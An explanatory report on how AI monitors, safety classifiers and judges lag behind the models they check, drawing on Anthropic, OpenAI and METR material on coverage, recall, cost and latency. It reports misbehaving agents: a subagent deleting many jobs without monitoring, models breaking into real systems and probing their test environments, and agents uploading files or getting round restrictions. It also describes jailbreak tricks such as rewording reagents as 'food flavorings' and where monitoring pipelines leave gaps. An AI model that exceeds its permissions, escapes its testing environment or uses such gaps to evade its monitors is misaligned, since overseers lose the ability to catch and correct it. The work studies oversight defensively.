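# Why monitoring and safety components lag behind the AI models they check

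## What are monitors, classifiers and judges, and how can they lag?

A company that offers an AI model to the public usually runs other programs beside it to catch harmful requests, answers and actions. The model that does the work, for customers or the company's own staff, is the production model, which research papers often call the policy. A monitor is a separate model or program that reads what the production model does and flags or blocks what looks harmful. Many monitors are safety classifiers, which sort text or actions into allowed and disallowed. A safety classifier that a developer releases for others to run alongside their own AI is usually called a guard model or guardrail model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, describes a guard model's task narrowly as reading a piece of content, deciding whether it is safe and, if it is not, naming the rule it breaks. A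 judge is a model that grades another model's output, in training or in testing, and returns a score rather than a classifier's label.

Most of these checks are AI models too, each with its own size, release date and training data. If a company upgrades the production model without updating the checks, they start to lag behind it. The consequences depend on where each check runs in the system and what it reads.

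### One request

Anthropic's first design for its Constitutional Classifiers added two classifiers to its chatbot, Claude. An input classifier read the user's prompt and an output classifier read Claude's answer, and either could block the exchange. Claude could also decline to answer because of its own training, without either classifier. Anthropic generated the classifiers' training examples from a written list of rules, the "constitution". The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but forbid help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%.

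Each classifier checked only one side of the conversation, though, and attackers exploited that. Some told the model to call reagents "food flavorings", so its answer looked harmless to a classifier that didn't have the question. Others scattered a harmful question through the functions of a codebase and had the model put it back together. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which checks the output in the context of the input. This more than halved successful jailbreaks by human red-teamers, testers who play the attacker.

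Anthropic then put a probe in front of the heavier classifier. The probe is a small classifier that reads the production model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes while producing each word) instead of its text. It screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a combination of probe and classifier for a final verdict. A flag at the first stage only triggers a second check, so Anthropic can set that stage to flag generously. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk vulnerability.

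### One long agent task

An agent is a production model that works in a loop of tool calls. It runs commands, edits files and opens web pages, and reads the results before its next step. It can therefore cause harm through what it does as well as what it writes. One example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) recorded the launch of the agent's "auto mode" on 24 March 2026. In this mode, a developer might ask the agent to clean up old branches in a code repository, then go to lunch.

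When the agent reads a file, web page or command output, a probe scans it for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted there to hijack the agent. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can then read files, and edit them inside the project folder, without a further check. For shell commands, web requests, edits elsewhere and starting subagents (further agents that take on part of the job), a classifier checks each proposed action before it runs. When auto mode launched, this classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

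Action blocking is one form of blocking check, which runs before an output or action takes effect and can stop it. If the agent tries to delete a batch of remote branches, the classifier should block the command, because the developer may have meant only the local ones. The agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to stop and ask a human.

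Anthropic gives this classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and it removes tool results because they can contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier loses some context. If the agent cancels a job by name, for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. Subagents cause a similar problem because they receive the main agent's instructions as though a user had written them. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates a task, while the record still shows whether the user asked for it, and again when the subagent returns its results.

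In offline monitoring, a monitor reads the logs, or a sample of them, after the task is over. It cannot undo a deletion, but it can look across a whole session and it leaves evidence. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on Anthropic's assessment of its own risks, describes an incident in which that evidence was missing. Some subagents inside the company ran without permission checks or monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

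Humans approve actions before they run and review what monitors flag afterwards. Approval prompts wear people down, which makes human approval a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where researchers had swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the testers might have taken more care with their own code, but Anthropic's real users also approve 97% of permission prompts.

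In the same work, Anthropic used a model as a judge to regrade real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. The judge scored each session on one scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of harm and on another for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Both percentages depend on the judge, because a judge that cannot recognise a subtle kind of damage will not count it in either group.

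### What there is to read

Checks differ in what they take as input. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four "oversight surfaces": internal activations, chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts), external actions, and communication between AI systems. Auto mode's classifier does not use the chain of thought, so it is close to what Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, calls action-only monitoring. Taylor considers this a minimum that is adequate when a harmful action is obviously incriminating but insufficient on its own.

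Monitors can catch much more when they read an agent's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave agents a main task and a secret side task, such as installing a software package with a known security hole, and asked monitors to spot the side task. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), monitors caught an average of 52% of the side tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 completed when they could not read its reasoning, and 80% when they could. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of innocent runs. These figures are rough because the test used only six main tasks and nine side tasks. Anthropic, however, found that its classifier was worse at catching overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. The two results need not conflict, because METR's agents were told to hide something and their reasoning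 often revealed it, whereas an overeager agent's messages tend to explain why the action is fine.

An AI system's monitorability is how readily monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. For chains of thought, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) says this requires that whenever a harmful action needs reasoning, the incriminating part appears in the text in a form the monitor can read. That part may be missing or unreadable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends investing in chain-of-thought monitoring but acknowledges that it will miss some misbehaviour.

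There is a formal way to keep the production model's contribution apart from the monitor's. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) writes X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought and Y for the property a monitor should detect, say, whether the model is cheating. Let α_Prompt be the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads only X, and α_CoT the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the chain of thought. The uplift from reading the reasoning is then

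δ = α_CoT − α_Prompt.

A real monitor has limited ability and will usually fall short of α_CoT. If δ is close to zero, the reasoning text adds almost nothing, so a better monitor would not extract more from it. The monitor is lagging only when δ is large and it still misses most cases.

### Recall, false positives and coverage

Three numbers describe how a check performs. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Coverage is the share of the model's activity it examines.

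Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions in a week, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor reads 60,000 of them, so coverage is 60%. If the harmful actions are spread evenly, 60 of them fall in the part it reads. It flags 48 of those 60, a recall of 80%. It also flags 599 of the 59,940 harmless actions it reads, a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor has caught 48 of the 100 harmful actions, which is coverage times recall (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48). Reviewers must check 647 flagged actions, of which about 7% are harmful.

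Of the 52 harmful actions that were missed, the monitor misread 12 and never read the other 40. A perfect monitor with the same coverage would catch 12 more, while running the existing monitor on everything would catch about 32 more. These figures assume that harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, which is generous because they may well cluster in the unmonitored ones.

Recall means little without the false-positive rate, because a developer can usually improve one by worsening the other. In Anthropic's test on real cases, the quick first pass of auto mode missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower second pass cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a recall of 83%. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate with both passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The figure also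 doesn't apply to sessions in which the classifier never runs. Anthropic reported that in mid-2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### Four ways to fall behind

People who say that safety components lag behind AI models may mean any of four things.

A monitor can lag because it runs on an older model than the one it checks. A company might launch a new production model in June and keep using a monitor built on last year's model. The difference in age is a poor measure of the difference in capability, because models do not improve at an even pace. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judged the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview to be worth several release cycles, while Anthropic describes its unreleased "Model 2" as only "somewhat more capable" than Claude Mythos 5. A monitor built on Opus 4.6 would therefore be much further behind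 Mythos Preview than one built on Mythos 5 would be behind Model 2.

A check can also lag in capability, regardless of its age. The capability gap is the difference in capability between the production model and the component that checks it. When auto mode launched, for example, a classifier running on Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic's mid-sized line, could be checking Opus 4.6, the larger model of the same generation. The classifier was weaker but not old. The reasons for choosing a smaller model are largely cost and speed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A more capable model might judge consent better, but the classifier also works from a stripped transcript, so capability may not explain every miss. Conversely, if last year's largest model checks this year's smallest, the check is older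 but may still be more capable.

Coverage lags when a company extends the use of its models faster than it extends its checks, or leaves a check switched off. Anthropic has classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on a large body of contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. However accurate the classifiers were, they could not detect anything in conversations they never received.

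A lag in scope is the easiest kind to overlook. A classifier trained on a list of harms can be new, capable and running everywhere, and still miss something that isn't on the list. In summer 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its standard cyber classifiers, which it had deliberately left off for those tests, target prohibited uses such as writing malware. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company built a classifier only afterwards to detect a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its testing environment, and to block the action before it runs. Coverage also lagged in this episode, because Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run.

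Different kinds of lag need different remedies. Rebuilding a monitor on a newer model fixes its age and probably narrows the capability gap, but it doesn't help with traffic that bypasses the monitor, and it may do little about a harm that the monitor's instructions never mention. Testing the claim that checks lag behind models therefore requires asking separately which kind of lag exists, why it arose, and how much harm it does. The amount of harm is the hardest to establish, because a check that misses something raises no flag, and companies tend to learn of the miss later, through the damage, an audit, or a test designed to provoke it.

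## How far behind the models are the monitors that companies run?

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only AI companies that have published details of how they monitor, offline, the agents their own staff use, so the lag can be roughly measured only at those two. In July 2026, the older of Anthropic's two monitors ran on a model at most about five months older than Claude Mythos 5, which staff were using, but the gap in capability was larger than the difference in age suggests. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its monitor ran on its strongest model. At both companies, monitoring covered only part of the agents' activity.

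### Anthropic's monitors in July 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers events up to 15 July. By then staff had access to Mythos 5 and to the somewhat stronger, unreleased Model 2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of the pipeline that checks how staff use these models. Two monitors read the logs. The first runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and receives only the production model's output, including its chain of thought. It passes whatever it flags to the second, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and also receives the prompts.

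Both check for severe departures from what the user wanted, deception, sabotage of the task, anything that weakens security or the alignment of future models, and attempts by an agent to make itself harder to observe.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the report of test results published with the model, dates it to early February 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April. Mythos 5 came out after Mythos Preview and was in use by 15 July, so Opus 4.6 is two to just over five months older than Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 also came out between 7 April and 15 July, so it and Mythos 5 were released at most about three months apart.

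A lag of a few months matters more here than in most software because Anthropic's models took an unusually large step in April. Anthropic wrote in its risk update for Mythos Preview that the model was "significantly more capable" than any earlier one and that staff used it more autonomously. It singled out software engineering and cybersecurity, the skills that help a model work around restrictions. Both monitors run on Opus models, and Opus 4.8 is weaker than Mythos Preview, although it is newer.

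### The gap on Anthropic's own index

Anthropic measures capability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Model 2 scores 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, a gap Zvi equates with about a month of progress. Zvi also notes that the Opus models are on the index's long-run trend line, while the Mythos models are several months ahead of it.

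These figures allow a rough estimate of the distance between an Opus monitor and a Mythos model. Let r be the trend's rise in points per month, a the number of months by which the monitor's model is older, and m the number of months by which the production model is ahead of the trend. Then

gap ≈ r × (a + m).

For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, r is about 1.5 and a is 2. If "several months" means that m is three to six, the gap is 7.5 to 12 points, or five to eight times the distance between Mythos 5 and Model 2. Most of that gap comes from m. This is a rough estimate, not a figure Anthropic has published, but it shows why release dates understate the lag.

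A single index can also understate a gap. Anthropic's CoBench tests whether models can find the root cause of real problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Model 2 is therefore one month ahead of Mythos 5 on the index and 12.5 percentage points ahead on CoBench. Zvi suspects that the index is too low for Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work without a full set of general skills. If so, the index is a poor guide to the gap between these two models, since the monitors have to follow Model 2's internal technical work.

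### From a flag to a human reader

Before a person sees a flag from either monitor, a second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool then picks out the most worrying cases. Anthropic's AI control researchers, who work on keeping models in check even if the models are misaligned, read around 50 transcripts a week and escalate some of them.

According to Zvi, the filtering reduces false positives by a factor of about 185. Without it, reviewers would face more than 9,000 false alarms a week if nearly all of the 50 transcripts turn out to be harmless and the same factor holds for live traffic. But the filtering also lowers recall. In two of the cases Anthropic tested, the second stage discarded most of the true positives that the monitors had caught.

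The filter adds a third factor to coverage times recall, so the chance that a human ever sees a harmful action is

P(seen) = coverage × recall of the monitor × share of true flags that survive the filter.

rud.is puts the share of agents' text that reaches the Opus 4.8 monitor at roughly half. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the monitor's recall is 90% and that the filter keeps 45% of true flags. Then P(seen) is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.45, or about 20%. Moving the monitor to a better model that catches 99% raises the result to 22%. Repairing the filter so that it keeps 90% raises it to about 40%. On numbers like these, the age of the monitor's model is the least of the pipeline's problems.

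Anthropic argues that such odds are acceptable because serious sabotage takes many steps. A model trying to do lasting damage would have to reason about it repeatedly, and Anthropic would need to catch it only once. If each step has an independent 20% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of ten steps is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

This argument assumes that the filter's misses are independent. Zvi objects that they may follow a pattern, in which case an attack that gets through at the first step may well get through at the other nine. A monitor weaker than the production model makes this worse if it can't recognise some kind of damage at all.

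Anthropic also argues that its current models are bad at acting covertly. They struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing down their reasoning, so a weaker model can catch them by reading it. If that is right, a monitor doesn't need to be as capable as the production model. The evidence comes largely from tests, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other safety claims would fail if this one were wrong.

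Someone from METR spent three weeks in February and March attacking the pipeline. They found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic has since patched some of them. The public version of Anthropic's report omits details of the known weaknesses. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important ones, and neither named them, which is mildly reassuring if the models were answering as well as they could.

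In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic described automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code use. After that summer's security incidents, it reported that by 31 August it had expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its leading models.

The production models have also advanced. By 11 November, the new top model was Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) called it the most powerful in the world. If Opus 4.6 was still being used to read logs then, the monitor was nine months old.

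### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI, by contrast, reported in March 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with its most powerful models, and that the monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought, and the more severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The monitor did not lag behind the agents in age or capability, because GPT-5.4 was the latest model and the agents ran on it or on older models.

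IT Brief Australia reported that over five months the system read tens of millions of trajectories (records of agent runs) and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. That is at most about one such alert per 10,000 trajectories. Some agents had tried to upload files to the public internet or get around restrictions, apparently because they were too focused on finishing the task. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage or scheming.

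OpenAI said that its latest monitor performed perfectly in a separate test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but added that the test is in several respects easier for a monitor than real deployments. OpenAI also said that the monitor caught everything employees had reported independently. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because employees mostly notice the obvious cases.

An obvious objection to using the strongest model as a monitor is that the model may end up checking itself. If GPT-5.4 were scheming, a second copy of GPT-5.4 might deliberately not report it. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system accepted this concern but still judged the strongest model to be the best main monitor for now, partly because most of the misbehaviour OpenAI sees is an excessive focus on completing the task. OpenAI also runs several monitors over each trajectory, some of them on older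 models. An older model is less able to follow a sophisticated attack but also less likely to share the new model's faults.

Companies have to upgrade a monitor repeatedly to keep it as capable as the models it checks. By July 2026, OpenAI's staff were using models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, so a monitor still running on GPT-5.4 would already have been behind. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already making changes that the exercise did not assess.

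One aim of that exercise was to estimate monitoring coverage, and *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives METR's figures. About 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that staff ran through OpenAI's general programming interface on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimate was between 75% and 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. OpenAI's 99.9% figure doesn't contradict these estimates, because it described coding traffic at an earlier date. Since coverage can differ this much within a company, a figure for one product shouldn't be applied to the whole company.

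### Checks that can stop an action

Unlike offline monitors, the checks that approve an agent's actions before they run have to answer quickly, and they can lag in capability rather than generation. When Claude Code's auto mode launched, for instance, its classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, while the agents it checked might be running the stronger Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also applies auto mode's classifiers, or a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), to the most autonomous agents its own staff run. It expects a capable model could get past the classifiers when it mattered, so it treats them as one layer among several. Opus 4.8 also reviews proposed code changes. Zvi infers that humans no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews. If so, the reviewing model's capability matters more than it did when a person read the same code afterwards.

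| Check | Model doing the checking | Model being checked | Difference in age | Which is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offline monitor of model output | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos 5 (between 7 April and 15 July 2026) | Monitor older by 2 to 5 months | Mythos 5, by a wide margin |
| Anthropic's offline monitor of prompts and output | Opus 4.8 (between 7 April and 15 July 2026) | Mythos 5, as above | About 3 months at most | Mythos 5 |
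| Anthropic's review of code changes | Opus 4.8, as above | Internal agents, including Model 2 (in use by 15 July 2026) | About 3 months at most | Model 2 |
| Claude Code's auto mode at launch | Sonnet 4.6 (in use by 24 March 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026), among others | Same generation | Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI's offline monitor in March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Internal coding agents, up to GPT-5.4 | None, or monitor newer | Equal, or the monitor |

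Four of the five rows fit the claim that checks lag behind models, but all four come from Anthropic, and the company that discloses the most will tend to look the worst in a table like this.

### Checkers as strong as the models they check

OpenAI's March arrangement is the clearest counterexample, but Anthropic also has some. It uses a Claude Mythos model to examine its reinforcement learning environments, where models in training attempt tasks and receive rewards. The Mythos model answers a questionnaire about each environment and judges whether the task would reward a model for seeking power or resources. So Anthropic uses a model from its strongest line as a checker, at least when the model can do the work before training begins and no user is waiting for an answer.

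A company that keeps its logs can recheck them later with a newer model than the one that produced them. After Anthropic discovered that its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations, it checked the stored transcripts with a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 5, which was probably newer than most of the models that had produced the conversations. A blocking check runs only once, with whatever model is in place at the time. Rechecking logs can't catch activity that left no record.

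A strong monitor can still fall behind when there is too much to check. Anthropic automatically reviews its training environments for flaws that let a model cheat, and a human has to decide what to do about each one flagged. In spring 2026 its teams were producing environments faster than this process could vet them. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, a problem that a newer monitoring model would not have fixed. These mistakes left flawed environments in training for longer.

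### What outsiders have been able to establish

Nearly everything above is a company's description of its own system. The broadest outside assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

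METR asked whether agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered their means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring.

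METR did not think the four companies could rely on monitoring to prevent a small rogue deployment. The obstacle to a robust one was the agents' limited ability. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, so safeguards left unchanged since March would have become less adequate by summer.

The report can't fill the gap in the public record on Google and Meta, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies. As a condition of METR's access, any participant could leave the pilot silently before approving the release of its private information. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, but the companies had no right to approve the report itself.

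METR's later review of Anthropic's August report was narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such a review can test Anthropic's reasoning but can't establish whether the monitors work as Anthropic describes.

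Outsiders cannot judge a whole monitoring pipeline from the results that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, according to a study from the 2026 winter fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that researchers construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged these attacks, but not how often the attacks passed the later filters and reached a person. OpenAI said that its monitor caught everything employees reported, but this leaves out whatever the employees missed.

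The fellowship study recommends that companies publish the share of model output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. Multiplying the first three gives an estimate of how much harm the whole system catches. The August Risk Report partly meets this recommendation by giving figures for what the second stage discards.

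The reliability of even complete figures would depend on whether the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, as the study recommends last. This is hard to achieve when the production model is stronger than the people and models writing the attacks. A monitor may catch every attack that Opus 4.8 can produce and still miss one that only Model 2 would produce.

The choice of model also affects whether a monitor can be trusted. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) observes that monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. It proposes that independent evaluators test separately whether monitors cover every internal deployment, whether they would detect a rogue one, and whether they are themselves trustworthy. OpenAI's March monitor was the same model as some of the agents it watched,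 so by that standard it was strong on capability but needed more evidence that it could be trusted.

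## Why is the monitor usually smaller and cheaper than the model?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the monitors that read logs after the event ran on large models, while the classifier that approved Claude Code's actions in real time ran on a mid-sized one. The drawbacks of checking explain much of this pattern. Every check uses computing power, may keep the user waiting and raises some false alarms. A small monitor uses less computing power and responds faster, but stronger models often raise fewer false alarms, which can favour a larger monitor.

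### Computing

The computing cost of a check depends mainly on the size of the monitor and how much it reads. As a rough guide,

monitoring cost ÷ generation cost ≈ s × v,

where s is the monitor's cost per token as a fraction of the production model's, and v is the number of tokens the monitor processes for each token the production model processes. If a monitor as large as the production model processes everything once, s and v are both 1 and the total bill doubles.

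In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compare running costs within one family of Claude models. Their four smaller classifiers cost about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run as the largest model.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers show how cost pushes a developer toward a smaller monitor. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built their prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was a mid-sized model at the time. The prototype resisted attacks well, but Anthropic acknowledged that it refused too many harmless queries and might be too expensive to deploy. The researchers then built a version on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. That version still added 23.7% to the cost of running the production model.

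In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the designs that led from the 2025 system to its successor. The table gives running costs relative to their rebuild of the 2025 system.

| Design | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
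| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the final system's extra computing at about 1%, which is consistent with the 0.8% you get by taking 3.5% of 23.7%. The table is weaker evidence on robustness, because counts of one, two and five vulnerabilities are too small to rank the last three designs.

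Part of the saving came from newer models and better engineering. When the researchers rebuilt the larger classifier on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a more efficient pipeline, its cost fell to a third. A newer monitor can therefore be cheaper than an old one, so computing costs are a better explanation for monitors' small size than for their age.

The 1% figure also covers only blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Monitoring agents for misbehaviour takes more computing. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it extended this kind of monitoring to all external use in which the model calls tools, "with significant compute cost".

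### Long agent tasks

An agent's transcript grows with every step. A monitor that approves each action usually needs the history to make sense of it, so it reads the whole transcript again each time. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The monitor reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens.

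The monitor has read about 5 million tokens to check 100,000. A task of 200 steps would require reading about 20 million, because the total grows with the square of the number of steps.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, derive the same quadratic growth and point out that a monitor avoids it by reading each message only once. However, their results show that a monitor without the full history misses more attacks in which the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent on their own. With up to 10% false positives allowed, the same model caught 78% of these attacks when it saw only the agent's current message and 94% when it saw the full history.

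Caching makes re-reading much cheaper. The server keeps the results of its computation on text it has already processed, and computes afresh only what is new. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) uses typical prices: a token read from the cache costs 0.1 times the normal price, and a token written to it costs 1.25 times. Over the 100 steps, the monitor reads 4.95 million tokens from the cache and 100,000 new ones, so it pays for the equivalent of

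0.1 × 4,950,000 + 1.25 × 100,000 = 620,000 tokens.

That is an eighth of the uncached bill but still six times the length of the transcript.

Measured savings are a little smaller. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), caching cut the cost of a long agent run from $2.03 to $0.37. Ferrao and Kumar found that caching made checking every action 3.7 times faster for a 27-billion-parameter monitor and 1.9 times faster for a 4-billion-parameter one.

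The caching discount disappears if the earlier text changes. One of the agents in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* keeps only its last ten screenshots, so from the tenth step the images change with every request and the cache no longer helps. In *Parsing the Stream*, caching saved only 8 cents of the 74-cent bill for an agent that worked from a curated, regularly refreshed history. A developer who shortens a monitor's input to save money can lose part of the discount.

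The production model's cost also rises as its transcript grows, because a coding agent re-sends its earlier context at every turn (*TurnCost*, 2026). A monitor of the same size that checks every step would therefore roughly double the cost of reading that context. If the same monitor reads the finished transcript once, it processes 100,000 tokens, about 16% of the roughly 620,000 the agent reads. This helps explain why a company can afford to use its strongest model for offline monitoring but not for approving every action. The 16% is close to OpenAI's 20%, but that may be a coincidence, since my example compares prices rather than computing.

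It is expensive to have a monitor write text as well as read it. On the same hardware, Ferrao and Kumar's base models took about ten times as long to judge a transcript when they wrote out their reasons before giving a score. A developer can therefore save money by using a smaller monitor or by letting it reason less.

### Delay

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it. A check on the whole answer cannot finish until the answer is complete. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds. A chatbot that holds the answer until the check finishes makes the user wait those 20 seconds plus the time the check takes, while streaming lets the user start reading almost at once.

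The check itself often takes less time than waiting for the full answer. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the documentation for a filtering service built on the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B, puts the check at about 500 milliseconds per request. When a customer asks for a streamed answer, one of Cloudflare's interfaces holds the text until it can deliver it all at once. Another streams the text and only logs the verdict, so the user still sees text that the guard model would have blocked. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a similar choice for developers. Blocking is the default, and the guide calls streaming "fast but less safe".

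As a compromise, Sharma and colleagues used an output classifier that predicts after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the stream if the score crosses a threshold. The classifier has only an unfinished answer to work from, and the system cannot take back words the user has already seen. During testing, an implementation error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

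Delays add up when an agent needs approval for each action. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) timed 33 systems that screen prompts and answers. The guard model Qwen3Guard 8B took 0.13 seconds to check an answer, and GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds. At those speeds, checking 100 actions would take 13 seconds with Qwen3Guard and nearly two minutes with GPT-5.2, and probably longer in practice, because agent transcripts are longer than the test items.

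### False alarms

Harmful conversations are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A monitor with 90% recall flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct.

The table shows what happens at lower false-positive rates if recall stays at 90%. The last column assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and works eight hours a day.

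| False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are correct | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% | about 1,050 |
| 0.01% | 900 | 10,000 | 8.3% | about 114 |
| 0.001% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% | about 20 |

At 0.01%, the company needs roughly a tenth as many reviewers, but more than nine in ten flags are still wrong. If the check blocks conversations instead of sending them to reviewers, the company wrongly refuses 100,000 customers a day in the first row and 10,000 in the second.

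Tightening the threshold usually lowers recall, though. If recall fell to 60% at the 0.01% setting, the monitor would miss 400 harmful conversations a day instead of 100.

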